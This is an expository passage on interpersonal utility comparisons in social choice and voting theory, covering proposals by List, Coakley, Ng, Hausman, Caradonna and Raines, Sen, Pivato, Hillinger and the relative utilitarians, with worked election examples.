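As the example of Ann's and Ben's pulses showed, such evidence supports a comparison only if utility produces the same outward signs in both people. List distinguishes three attitudes to this assumption. A realist thinks it is true, perhaps because feelings depend on bodily states in the same way in everyone. Harsanyi defended it as good scientific method, arguing that if two people behave alike in every observable respect, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". A sceptic replies,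 in words List quotes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all".

List argues that comparisons are possible even if the sceptic is right that the evidence doesn't settle them. He uses the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and on Quine's view no observation of the speaker could settle which. Translators choose "rabbit" because it is simpler and fits their conventions, and these are good reasons even though the evidence doesn't force the choice. List thinks we can choose between rival comparisons of utility in the same way. But a convention about utility would be harder to agree on, because it would affect who wins elections.

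List also suggests choosing two situations and stipulating that moving from one to the other is worth the same to everyone. Suppose the two situations are destitution and comfort. Voter 1 considers life under A as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of comfort and a 30% chance of destitution, and life under B as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of comfort and a 40% chance of destitution. For voter 1, electing A rather than B is then worth 0.10 of the gap between destitution and comfort. If the other two voters each give 65% for A and 69% for B, electing B is worth 0.04 of the gap to each of them, and A is the utilitarian winner by 0.10 to 0.08. The lotteries measure each voter's gain, but comparing the gains depends on the stipulation, which List describes as normative. A monk may care much less about comfort than a banker. List allows for this by letting the two situations differ from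 person to person, but then someone has to decide which situations correspond.

Davidson thought that comparison begins as soon as we interpret other people's behaviour, because we cannot make sense of it without projecting some of our own beliefs and desires onto them. Rossi, another philosopher, added in 2011 that when we interpret other people, we assume they would form the same preferences as we would in the same circumstances. Gandjour objects that a full account also has to compare people in different circumstances. He argues that in those cases Rossi's approach can show how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, but not how much of one person's loss another person's gain would offset.

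### Justified beliefs from rankings

Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, treats interpersonal comparison as an ordinary problem of forming beliefs from incomplete evidence. He imagines students who each write down the city they were born in, an author's surname and the species of their first pet. An investigator sees none of the words and learns only how each student ranks their three words by length. Coakley asks whether the investigator can form a justified belief about which category has the most letters across all the students.

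Coakley says yes, based on two principles. Unbiasedness requires treating information from different individuals alike unless there is a reason not to. Coherence requires beliefs about a total to follow beliefs about its parts. Together, these principles support a simple count. For each student, a category gains a point for each of the other two categories whose word is shorter than its own and loses a point for each whose word is longer. The table applies this count to five of his students, with the number of letters in each word in brackets.

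| Student | City | Author | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mat | Cambridge (9) | LeCarre (7) | Dog (3) |
| Barry | York (4) | Orwell (6) | Snake (5) |
| Shahed | Pittsburgh (10) | Brown (5) | Cat (3) |
| Kevin | Canterbury (10) | Rowling (7) | Rabbit (6) |
| Sarah | Ramsgate (8) | Rushdie (7) | Alligator (9) |
| Score from rankings | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Actual letters | 41 | 32 | 26 |

The count puts the categories in the right order here, although one pet with a very long name could have made the order wrong. Coakley claims only that the belief would be justified, not that it would always be true. He thinks the same reasoning applies to welfare. If we know nothing that distinguishes one person's gains from another's, we should give them equal weight, either as a matter of scientific method or because everyone deserves equal moral concern.

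Robbins made a similar assumption only for convenience, so he and Coakley disagree about whether a lack of evidence for a difference justifies believing there is none. Even on Coakley's view, evidence that one voter has more at stake would be a reason to stop giving everyone equal weight.

Coakley also warns against counting only the options that happen to be under consideration. Suppose a king can take all of a peasant's property, take half, or take three quarters and spend a week digging turnips. The king prefers these options in that order, while the peasant would rather lose half than three quarters, and three quarters than everything. The count gives 2 to taking half, 0 to taking everything and −2 to taking three quarters, so it ranks taking everything above taking three quarters. Coakley calls this absurd and blames the short list of options. To learn about welfare, we would need rankings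 of many more situations, chosen for the evidence they provide. Election candidates aren't chosen for that purpose, so a count of voters' rankings of them has the same defect.

### The smallest noticeable gain

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a natural unit of pleasure, the smallest increase that a person can notice. He assumed that these increases are equal for everyone, as a first principle that nobody could prove. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who developed the idea in 1975, points out that people cannot detect every difference. Someone may prefer 2 spoons of sugar in their coffee to 1.5, but cannot taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999. Changes in how people feel therefore come in steps, and an observer could in principle count them.

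Ng derived equal weights for these steps from a principle about majorities. Under this principle, society is better off if at least half of the people notice an improvement and nobody else notices a loss. Likewise, it is worse off if at least half notice a loss and nobody else notices an improvement. Between these cases, if half the people gain and the other half lose an amount just too small to notice, social welfare stays the same, provided that it has no sudden jumps.

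If Ann and Ben each gain one of these small units while Cat and Dan each lose one, social welfare does not change. It also does not change if Ann and Cat then each gain a unit while Ben and Dan each lose one. After both changes, Ben and Cat are back where they started, Ann has gained two units and Dan has lost two. Two units for Ann therefore exactly offset two units for Dan. The same steps work for any other pair, so society must add up everyone's units with equal weight.

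The weak point is the assumption that a noticeable step is worth the same to everyone. Suppose two patients go from agony to complete relief, and one can distinguish 100 levels of pain along the way while the other can distinguish only 20. Counting steps gives the first patient's relief five times the weight, but that patient may just be better at telling similar pains apart. Ng can reply that only what people feel matters to happiness, and Ng (1997) argues that happiness is more important than choice, preference or income. But two people can both feel a step without feeling it to the same degree. The principle about majorities doesn't prove that the steps are equal, because it already gives a noticeable gain to any half of the population priority over an unnoticeable loss to the other half. That priority is a value judgement about whose gains count, and Robbins could accept it as one.

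An election would add a practical difficulty, because voters care about taxes, wars and the courts as well as their own sensations, and nobody knows how many noticeable steps separate one president from another.

### Position between the best and the worst

Many economists use utility to represent the satisfaction of preferences, and they count a preference as satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whatever the person feels. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman asked what it would mean to compare two people's utilities on this view. If a utility number indicates only how high an option stands in a person's ranking, then Jill is better off than Ira when her situation stands higher in her ranking than Ira's situation stands in his.

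A ranking without distances is enough to compare people only when at least one of them is at the top or the bottom. Two people in the middle cannot be compared by counting the options below them, because we can divide options as finely as we like, and lotteries add infinitely many more. A cardinal scale does not help if it has no limits, because everyone is then infinitely far from both ends. But if each person's scale has a highest value M and a lowest value m, we can calculate a position between them,

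(u(x) − m) / (M − m),

and changing the scale's zero or unit makes no difference to it. If Jill is at 0.8 and Ira at 0.6, her preferences are satisfied to a greater extent.

Hausman argued that anyone who takes the preference view literally has to compare people in this way. A person at the bottom of their ranking has none of their preferences satisfied, so Jill's bottom cannot be lower than Ira's. The argument does not appeal to fairness, and it concerns the best and worst things a person has ever conceived of, whereas a voter who rescales scores uses only the best and worst candidates.

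The formula oddly implies that someone with a gift for imagining bliss is worse off than a less imaginative neighbour with the same house and income, because the imaginative person's maximum is higher. Hausman blamed this on the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, rather than on the formula. He argued that morality requires acceptable comparisons, and that if preference satisfaction cannot provide them, welfare must be something else. In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a 1996 reply with the same main title as Hausman's article, Weintraub denies that Hausman showed his formula to be the only one available. Weintraub adds that requiring ethically acceptable comparisons would also count against other plausible theories of the good.

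There are simpler reasons to distinguish welfare from preference. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and McPherson point out that people's preferences are not always self-interested, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. Both points apply to voters. A pensioner may give a candidate the top score for the sake of people not yet born, and that score would not measure the pensioner's own welfare. Hausman and McPherson still regard preferences as good but fallible evidence of welfare. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) replies that they have yet to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare.

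### A common unit outside people's minds

In 1957 the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that there seemed to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find out how their units of utility are related. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, propose a general definition of such a thing. They begin with people whose utility for two goods has the form

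uₛ(x₁, x₂) = vₛ(x₂) + x₁,

which economists call quasilinear. Let x₁ be pounds and x₂ the size of the local park. The function vₛ can differ from person to person, but t extra pounds always add t to everyone's utility. If enlarging the park adds 50 to Ann's utility and takes 20 from Ben's, these numbers mean that Ann values it as much as an extra £50 and that Ben would need £20 to make up for it. The total rises by 30.

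The general version replaces pounds with what Caradonna and Raines call a virtual commodity. This is a family of changes to the state of society, written φₜ, one for each amount t. Adding an amount of zero leaves everything as it was, and adding t and then t′ has the same effect as adding t + t′ at once. Utilities are comparable if a single virtual commodity satisfies

uₛ(φₜ(x)) = uₛ(x) + t

for every person s, every state x and every amount t that it is feasible to add. The commodity does not have to be a physical good. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of their consumption, multiplying all consumption by eᵗ adds exactly t to each person's utility. Moving probability from a bad outcome to a good one can also serve as a unit.

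Caradonna and Raines then consider a planner who ranks states using these comparable utilities. The planner assumes only unit comparability, treats people alike, obeys Arrow's independence condition, and favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody. They prove that the only way to meet all these conditions is to add up the utilities. Earlier theorists proved much the same by assuming the common unit that Caradonna and Raines get from the virtual commodity.

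Many sets of utilities do not meet the theory's conditions. The possible states must form a continuous space with at least two dimensions, and utility must vary smoothly across it. At every state, some small change must raise everyone's utility at the same rate. If no change would please everyone, there is no common unit. Lotteries between two candidates therefore provide no common unit whenever voters disagree, because any change in the odds pleases one side and displeases the other.

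Even when welfare is expressed in money, the amounts may not have a common unit across people. Caradonna and Raines describe three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Economists often express a household's welfare as the amount of money it would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as it is now. The sum of these amounts is higher under one reform. But in this example the amounts have no common unit, while their logarithms do, and the sum of the logarithms is higher under the other reform.

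A set of preferences may also have several common units, and the choice of unit can change how the options rank. Suppose two voters both put C last. Voter 1 gains twice as much from replacing C with A as from replacing C with B, while voter 2 gains half as much from A as from B. We could treat either the move from C to A or the move from C to B as worth one unit to both voters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
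| Voter 1, if C to A is one unit | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Voter 2, if C to A is one unit | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Voter 1, if C to B is one unit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2, if C to B is one unit | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

B wins with one unit and A with the other, although neither voter's preferences over lotteries change. According to Caradonna and Raines, Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open because they depend on the choice of unit. They prove that if people's preferences over lotteries are varied enough, the possible units form a small family. Choosing one unit from that family requires further economic or moral reasons.

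Caradonna and Raines define when a planner can treat utilities as having a common unit without contradiction. They do not claim that their numbers measure how people feel. In the park example, a pound adds the same amount to Ann's utility as to Ben's because of how we wrote the utilities down. If Ann is rich and Ben is poor, the pound may still do much more for Ben. Greaves and Lederman call it "highly implausible" that an extra dollar brings everyone the same gain in well-being regardless of their wealth.

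### Which comparisons an election could use

A secret ballot does not tell election officials who cast it, so they cannot look at a voter's circumstances as the cook can look at a guest's face. They could try to put List's stipulation on the ballot by telling voters that a difference of 100 points means a change as large as moving from destitution to comfort. But voters might find that hard to judge, and officials could not tell an honest 100 from an exaggerated one. Officials could instead ask voters how much money they would give up to get their way, which would use a unit like that of Caradonna and Raines, but poorer voters would tend to offer less for the same stake.

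Comparisons of voters' utilities are easier to use before an election, when choosing the voting method. Lehtinen argues that his tests on invented electorates are legitimate as long as the theorist uses the same utilities to test every method. Such tests can support one method over another, but they cannot identify the utilitarian winner of a real election.

Officials would not always need an exact comparison. In the election between A and B, evidence too rough to determine the right multiplier for voter 1's utilities could still show that the multiplier is well above or well below the threshold of 0.8.

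## The case for partial comparisons

Officials who don't know the exact exchange rate between two voters' utilities may still know that some rates are absurd. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only cases where people's welfare is fully comparable or not comparable at all. Many ordinary judgements fit neither case. In a later example of Sen's, quoted by Roberts, we can accept that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, without knowing how to convert his pleasure into any one Roman's suffering.

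### A range of exchange rates

Sen's method starts with a utility scale for each person and a set of admissible weights for converting these scales into a common unit. Option x ranks above option y only if

w₁[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + … + wₙ[uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)] > 0

for every admissible choice of weights. If some choices favour x and others favour y, the method leaves the pair undecided. The resulting ranking is still transitive, because if every choice of weights puts x above y and y above z, every choice also puts x above z.

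In Roberts's version, a number b between 0 and 1 limits how far two people's weights can differ. The ratio wᵢ/wⱼ must be at least b for every pair. When b is 1, everyone has the same weight and the method is ordinary utilitarianism. When b is close to 0, x ranks above y only if hardly anyone loses by moving from y to x, since a large enough weight on a single loser would reverse the result.

Suppose a compromise candidate, D, joins the earlier election between A and B.

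| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Let each voter's weight lie anywhere between 1/2 and 2. This is the same as setting b at 1/4, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. A's lead over B is 10w₁ − 4w₂ − 4w₃. It is lowest when voter 1 has a weight of 1/2 and the others have 2, which gives 5 − 16 = −11. It is highest when voter 1 has a weight of 2 and the others have 1/2, which gives 20 − 4 = 16. The lead can be negative or positive, so the ranking of A and B is undecided.

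D's lead over B is 10w₁ − w₂ − w₃, which is never below 5 − 4 = 1, so D ranks above B for all admissible weights. D also ranks above A, because voter 1 likes the two equally and the other voters prefer D. The method therefore selects D without anyone having worked out exactly how voter 1's utility compares with voter 2's. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer B to D, and pairwise majority would elect B.

Narrowing the range of weights settles more pairs. D's lead over B is smallest when voter 1 has a weight of b and the others have a weight of 1, which makes it 10b − 2. With the same weights, A's lead over B is 10b − 8.

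| Lowest permitted ratio between two weights | What every admissible choice of weights agrees on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | D above A |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | D above A, D above B |
| Above 0.8 | D above A, A above B |

To determine that D wins, officials need to know only that b is above 0.2. They would need much better information to rank A against B.

Having many voters doesn't make close contests easier to rank. If every voter gives 1 to one of two candidates, A and B, and 0 to the other, A ranks above B only if b times the number of A's supporters exceeds the number of B's. With b at 1/4, A needs more than 80% of the vote, and with b at 1/2, more than two thirds. The Nero case is easy because it is lopsided. If a million Romans each lose one unit, then even with b at 1/1,000 the fire ranks below saving the city unless Nero gains at least 1,000 units.

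We may also know only the order of people's gains and losses. If voter 1 gains more from A than voter 2 loses, and voter 2 loses more than voter 3, we still can't tell whether the gain exceeds the two losses combined. Roberts proves that if a rule may use only the order of people's gains and losses between the two options it is ranking, it must either add up two people's utilities and ignore everyone else or follow a dictator's preferences. He assumes that the rule must rank every pair and respect unanimous preferences. Other options can supply the missing information. If voter 2 would lose as much in moving from some option z to A as voters 2 and 3 together lose when A replaces B, we can compare that single loss with voter 1's gain.

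### An incomplete ordering of lives

Sen took each person's utility scale as given. Pivato's *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2010) starts instead from an ordering of the conditions a person can be in. Each condition combines a physical state, such as health and wealth, with a psychological state, such as personality, beliefs and desires. The ordering may rank Zara above Juan if she is healthy and safe and he is in a concentration camp, but leave them unranked if their circumstances are similar. Because each condition includes a psychological state, the same ordering can compare a depressed patient with the person they would become after treatment.

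*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) requires the ordering to meet two conditions. It must agree with each person's own ranking of physical states. And whatever state one person is in, there must be some physical state, possibly an extreme one, that would make another person at least as well off, and some physical state that would make them no better off.

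The gaps in a partial comparison may exist either because we do not know who is better off or because there is no fact about who is better off. Pivato compares the second case to special relativity, in which it can be neither true nor false that one distant event happened before another.

Even with these gaps, we can rank some policies. One method ranks policy y at least as high as policy x if we can match the people under x one-to-one with people under y who are at least as well off. Pivato borrows an example from Harsanyi about a spare ticket to a Chopin concert. Isolde loves Chopin and would be miserable without the ticket, while Jack only wants an evening out. Let x give the ticket to Jack and y give it to Isolde. Suppose that Isolde would be better off with the ticket than Jack would be with it, and that Jack would be better off without it than Isolde would be without it. We can then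 match Jack under x to Isolde under y, and Isolde under x to Jack under y. Each match is to someone better off, so Isolde should get the ticket, and we don't need to measure anyone's gain to conclude this.

This method often cannot rank two options. If a wealthy 51% of the population would each give up a little money to bring the destitute other 49% a fortune, there may be nobody afterwards who is as well off as the richest people were before, and so nobody to pair with them. Pivato calls the method "much less decisive than simple majority vote". A more egalitarian method ranks y at least as high as x if, for each person under y, there is someone under x who is no better off. If all welfare levels can be compared, this method is maximin.

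Adding up gains requires comparing changes in people's welfare. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, assumes that we can sometimes say that one change improves a person's welfare more than another change improves someone else's. Many utility functions may fit these judgements. One social change ranks above another if it produces a larger total gain under all of them. This method is close to Sen's. Pivato proves that removing some of the functions preserves every ranking already reached and may add new ones. But he points out that the reasons for removing a function may be ethical, for instance that it gives health too little weight compared with wealth.

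### When errors average out

Sen's method ranks A above B only if A would still have the higher weighted total of utility when all of A's supporters have low weights and all of B's have high ones. That pattern would be extremely unlikely in a large electorate if voters' weights varied for unrelated reasons. In *Statistical utilitarianism*, Pivato (2013) argues that officials can in that case add up voters' utilities without knowing the weights and still come close to the best result.

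Let cᵢ be the unknown number that converts voter i's utilities into a common unit. Officials want to know the average of cᵢuᵢ(a) for each candidate a, but they observe only uᵢ(a) + eᵢ(a), where eᵢ(a) is an error. Pivato makes these assumptions:

- The numbers cᵢ are independent of one another. Each has an expected value of 1 and a variance no greater than some fixed σ_c².
- For each candidate, voters' errors are independent of one another, with an expected value of 0 and a variance no greater than some fixed σ_e². The errors are also independent of the numbers cᵢ.
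- For each candidate, the average of the squares of voters' utilities stays below some fixed M².

The utilities uᵢ can otherwise follow any pattern. With n voters, the true average for candidate a differs from the observed one by

(1/n) × the sum over all voters of [(cᵢ − 1)uᵢ(a) − eᵢ(a)].

Every term in the sum has an expected value of 0. The variance of the whole expression is at most (M²σ_c² + σ_e²)/n, which shrinks towards 0 as the electorate grows.

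Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, applies this argument to range voting. Suppose every voter gives their best candidate 1 and their worst 0, and scores the others according to their utilities, apart from random errors. Then cᵢ is the voter's stake, the true difference in welfare between their best and worst candidates. With m candidates, the probability that the winner falls more than δ short of the highest possible average welfare is below p if

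n ≥ 4m(σ_c² + σ_e²) / (pδ²).

For example, suppose there are three candidates, voters make no reporting errors, and their stakes have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. An electorate of 480,000 then has at least a 99% chance of electing a candidate whose average utility is within 0.05 of the highest.

The required number of voters rises with the number of candidates because the averages must be accurate for every candidate who might win. Pivato's 2013 formula omitted the number of candidates. In one example it gave 600,000 voters, but the corrected formula requires 300,000 per candidate, so the original figure is right only for a two-candidate race.

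Voting methods that collect less information from each voter require stronger assumptions. For the Borda count, Pivato assumes that every voter's utilities come from the same probability distribution, whatever order the voter ranks the candidates in. If there are three candidates and the distribution is symmetric, the Borda count will almost certainly elect the utilitarian winner in a large enough electorate. With more candidates, the Borda count's evenly spaced points may not be best. For seven candidates and utilities drawn independently from a bell curve, the best scores from first place to last are about 1, 0.56, 0.26, 0, −0.26, −0.56 and −1. Approval voting has a similar guarantee if voters' utilities for the candidates they approve come from one distribution, their utilities for the rest come from another with a lower average, and both distributions are the same for all voters.

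Pairwise majority elects the utilitarian winner if, for every two candidates, the average and the median of voters' utility gaps favour the same one. Pivato shows that this condition is very likely to hold in large electorates under several common models of opinion. It fails in the election with candidate D, where the utility gaps (D minus B) are 10, −1 and −1. With equal weights, the average favours D and the median favours B.

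### When stakes depend on opinion

A larger electorate removes only errors that are as likely to favour one side as the other. Suppose 600,000 voters prefer B and 400,000 prefer A, whose main promise is to cancel a dam that would flood those 400,000 voters' homes. Everyone gives their preferred candidate 1 and the other 0, so B wins range voting by 600,000 to 400,000. If the average stake is 2 for A's supporters and 1 for B's, the true totals are 800,000 for A and 600,000 for B. With a hundred times as many voters in the same proportions, B would still win, although A would be the better choice.

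In this electorate, the expected value of cᵢ − 1 is not 0 for each voter, so the terms in the sum no longer cancel. B is the utilitarian winner only if A's supporters have, on average, less than 1.5 times as much at stake as B's supporters.

Pivato rules out such cases by assumption. In the 2013 paper, he notes that his model for the Borda count does not allow voters with some rankings to have systematically stronger preferences than voters with other rankings. He also says that giving every cᵢ an expected value of 1 loses no generality, because we can rescale the utilities of any voter whose expected value is different. But officials could rescale them only if they already knew the expected values. In the dam election, they would have to count each ballot from the flooded area twice.

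Voters' stakes can also be correlated without favouring either side on average. Members of a community may share a local industry, so their stakes rise and fall together. If a million voters belong to 100 equal communities, and everyone in a community has the same stake and opinion, their stakes average out no better than those of 100 independent voters. Pivato acknowledges in the 2016 paper that data suggest voters are not independent, and says his results extend to correlated voters if the correlation is not too strong. That extension would not help in the dam election, where the problem is that average stakes differ between the two sides.

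He proposes surveying a sample of voters to learn how utilities are distributed before choosing a voting rule. To detect a difference like the one over the dam, the survey would have to compare the stakes of the two groups. Comparing two groups is easier than comparing every pair of voters, and the survey could use a stipulated unit, such as List's gap between destitution and comfort. It would still require an interpersonal comparison.

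The statistical results also assume that comparisons are, in Pivato's words, "meaningful in principle". If no fact determines how voter 1's gain compares with voter 2's, cᵢ has no true value for the errors to average around. Sen's method doesn't depend on such a fact, because the admissible weights can represent all the equally acceptable comparisons.

### Undecided elections

A government can postpone a policy when different weights rank the options differently, but an election has to fill an office. Sen's method could eliminate every candidate who ranks below another under every set of weights, and a second rule could choose among the rest. If A, B and D run, only D remains. If only A and B run, both remain, and B wins if the second rule is majority voting.

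Roberts suggests assigning probabilities to the possible weights and choosing the option with the highest expected total. If the three weights are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/2 and 2, A's expected lead over B is 2.5. This method always produces a ranking, but the result can depend on whose unit we use. Suppose voters 2 and 3 have the same unit, and one of voter 1's units is equally likely to be worth three of theirs or a third of one. In their units, A wins with an expected total of about 16.7 to B's 8, but in voter 1's units, B wins with about 13.3 to A's 10.

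Roberts also sees merit in a compromise that ranks two options only when one is very probably better. With the weights between 1/2 and 2, the probability that A is better than B is about two in three. Whether that is enough to rank A above B depends on a threshold that someone would have to choose.

### Who sets the weights

A range of weights has no meaning until we choose the scales it applies to. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 each score their favourite 1 and their least favourite 0. Voter 1 then scores D 1 above B, and the other two each score B 0.25 above D. With weights between 1/2 and 2, D's total lead over B now runs from −0.5 to 1.75, so D no longer ranks above B. On these ballots, the range allows no voter's stake to be more than four times another's. On the original scales, it allowed voter 1's stake to be anywhere from five eighths to ten times that of each other voter. Officials would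 have to decide which of these limits on voters' stakes they believed.

Applying one range to everyone at least treats voters alike, and it does not imply that their stakes are equal. A government that could set separate ranges for farmers and city-dwellers might choose ranges that favor its own candidates.

Pivato considers giving the task to a jury whose members each make their own interpersonal comparisons. The jury's ordering would include only the comparisons on which all members agree. Even a two-thirds majority rule could produce a cycle like Condorcet's. But requiring unanimity gives each juror a veto. On the original scales, if one juror thought a unit of voter 1's utility might be worth only a sixth of a unit of the others', D's lead over B could be as low as 10/6 − 2, or about −0.33, and the jury could not rank D above B.

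## The case for giving every voter the same scale

If nobody can agree on how much each voter has at stake, officials could give all voters the same weight on principle. Most elections already do this by counting one vote per person. Defenders of that practice argue that citizens deserve an equal say, whether or not they care equally about the result. A shared scale for scores has a similar defence. On this view, a 10 from one voter should count as much as a 10 from another because the two voters are equals, however strongly each of them feels.

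### Voter sovereignty

The economist Hillinger (2004), in *On the Possibility of Democracy and Rational Collective Choice*, writes that a voting scale has a top and a bottom and is the same for everyone, which gives all voters the same power to influence the outcome. Without these limits, a single voter could decide an election by giving a favourite an enormous score, as Macé (2015) points out in *Voting with Evaluations*. On a scale from 0 to 10, no ballot can put one candidate more than 10 points ahead of another. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives a similar reason for rescaling the utilities that people report.

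Hillinger's main argument in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting* (2005) is that nothing justifies restricting how voters use the scale. Plurality voting has two scores, 1 and 0, but a voter may give only one 1. He compares this to measuring a pile of sticks against a metre rule and allowing only one of them to be longer than a metre. The Borda count makes voters use every score exactly once, although no teacher would mark a class of 30 by giving the best student 30 points, the next 29, and so on down to 1. If voters may give any available score to any candidate, plurality becomes approval voting. Hillinger prefers a method with three scores, −1, 0 and 1, so that people can vote against a candidate as well as for one. With five candidates, a voter has 5 possible ballots under plurality, 30 under approval voting and 240 under his method, excluding ballots that give every candidate the same score.

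Hillinger calls this freedom voter sovereignty and knows of no argument against it. He also thinks Robbins's doubts about what economists can claim don't apply to elections, because voters make the decision there.

The argument supports free scoring more strongly than it supports adding the scores. Majority judgment gives voters the same freedom without adding their scores. Hillinger lists addition as a separate condition and supports it mainly by noting that customer surveys, opinion polls and schools add or average their ratings.

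Macé gives a better reason to add up scores. If a voter gives two candidates the same score, whether that score is high or low shouldn't affect which of the two wins, because the voter has no preference between them. Macé proves that a rule that meets this condition, treats voters alike, always rewards a higher score and has no sudden jumps must assign a value to each score and add up the values. The proof requires at least three voters and a continuous scale from 0 to 1. It also assumes that a score counts the same whoever gives it, which is what the fairness defence is meant to justify.

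Hillinger sometimes mixes that defence with claims about utility. He imagines selfish delegates choosing a voting method for future elections, each expecting to be equally likely to cast any of the future ballots. He argues that they would all choose to add scores because that maximises the average score they can expect. But a delegate would care about the average score only if a 7 on one ballot represented as much utility as a 7 on any other. Someone who defends the shared scale purely as a rule of fairness does not need this assumption, but without it cannot claim that the candidate with the most points is the utilitarian winner.

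### Equal limits and unequal use

Voters with the same scale may use different amounts of it. In the earlier election with three voters, A won because voters 2 and 3 used only four of their ten points. A defender of that result can say that these two voters chose to use less influence than they had, as people do when they stay at home on polling day.

Compulsory rescaling removes that choice, because officials would stretch each ballot so that the voter's best candidate gets the top score and the worst gets the bottom one. This could change many ballots. Hillinger reports that after the 2004 US presidential election, Smith and two colleagues asked 122 people to score seven candidates from 0 to 100, and only a minority used the full range. He took this as a sign that people were scoring sincerely.

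The two systems also respond differently when a candidate withdraws. Hillinger answers Arrow's example of the disappearing third candidate by pointing out that scores given against a fixed standard would not change. Compulsory rescaling can change the scores, but it also keeps people who are reluctant to give extreme scores from losing influence to people who are happy to give them.

### Relative utilitarianism

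Relative utilitarianism applies compulsory rescaling to utilities. If Mᵢ is person i's utility for their best option and mᵢ their utility for the worst, it ranks each option x by the total

R(x) = the sum over all people of (uᵢ(x) − mᵢ) / (Mᵢ − mᵢ).

A person who likes every option equally adds 0 to every total. As in Hausman's formula, the zero and unit of each person's scale make no difference. In terms of Harsanyi's weighted sum, each person's weight is 1/(Mᵢ − mᵢ).

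In the election between A, B and the compromise candidate D, voter 1's utilities are 10, 0 and 10, and the other two voters each have 0, 4 and 3. Relative utilitarianism gives voter 1 a weight of 1/10 and the others 1/4 each. The weighted totals are 1 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for D, so D wins.

The rule needs only cardinal, non-comparable utilities, and it has no dictator. Its ranking of two options depends on each person's best and worst options, so it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Sen's theorem does not rule it out. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) gave up independence deliberately so that the social ranking could respond to the intensity of preferences, which they judge using other options. Arrow himself wrote in 1967, as Baccelli records, that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons".

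Baccelli concludes that relative utilitarianism does compare people, although it starts from utilities with no common unit. Moving from B to D takes voter 1 from their worst candidate to their best, and moves voter 2 down a quarter of the distance between their best and worst. These fractions are the same whatever units we choose for the two voters. But they are facts about each voter's preferences over the three candidates, so treating equal fractions as equally important requires a further argument.

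### Arguments for equal weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, and several economists have looked for conditions that would. Dhillon and Mertens proved that only relative utilitarianism satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. Instead of full independence, they require the rule to ignore redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the others is exactly as good for every person, as when everyone values E the same as a coin toss between A and B.

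Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof with closely related conditions. They begin with a weighted sum of utilities that run from 0 to 1, and add three conditions:

- **Separability.** The rate at which society trades one person's gains against another's depends only on those two people's preferences. A planner therefore can't give someone extra weight because few others share their views.
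- **Invariance.** The rate doesn't change if people change their minds only about redundant options. When enough different preferences are possible, this implies that a person's weight can't depend on their preferences at all. A planner therefore can't give less weight to people with bad taste.
- **Anonymity.** The rule treats everyone alike, so all the weights are equal.

Dhillon and Mertens use a weaker condition than separability, but they also require continuity, which prevents certain sudden changes in the social ranking. Börgers and Choo point out that without continuity, Dhillon and Mertens's other conditions would let a person's weight depend on how many people have identical preferences.

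These proofs require many options. Börgers and Choo assume more than six times as many options as people, which they find reasonable for tax codes, but an election with a million voters would then need more than six million possible candidates. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) requires only four more options than twice the number of people, but it proves that with even slightly fewer, other rules also meet its conditions. The theorems therefore cannot show that relative utilitarianism is the only fair rule for a large electorate and a short list of possible candidates.

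Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a more direct argument. They measure how strongly someone prefers p to q by the difference between p and q on that person's 0-to-1 scale. Suppose that Ann prefers p, Ben prefers q just as strongly, and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark require society to be indifferent too. If the strength of each preference is d, moving from q to p changes Harsanyi's sum by w₁d − w₂d, where w₁ and w₂ are Ann's and Ben's weights. Society must be indifferent, so this change must be zero, which requires equal weights. The same argument works for any two people, provided that for each person there is some pair of lotteries that only that person cares about.

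The conclusion follows easily because the condition already measures equal strength on the 0-to-1 scale. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that measuring strength this way is a moral choice, which treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". Like Robbins, they do not present equal capacity as a scientific finding. Someone who wanted to give Ann more weight could agree that equal claims deserve equal treatment but deny that her claim and Ben's were equal.

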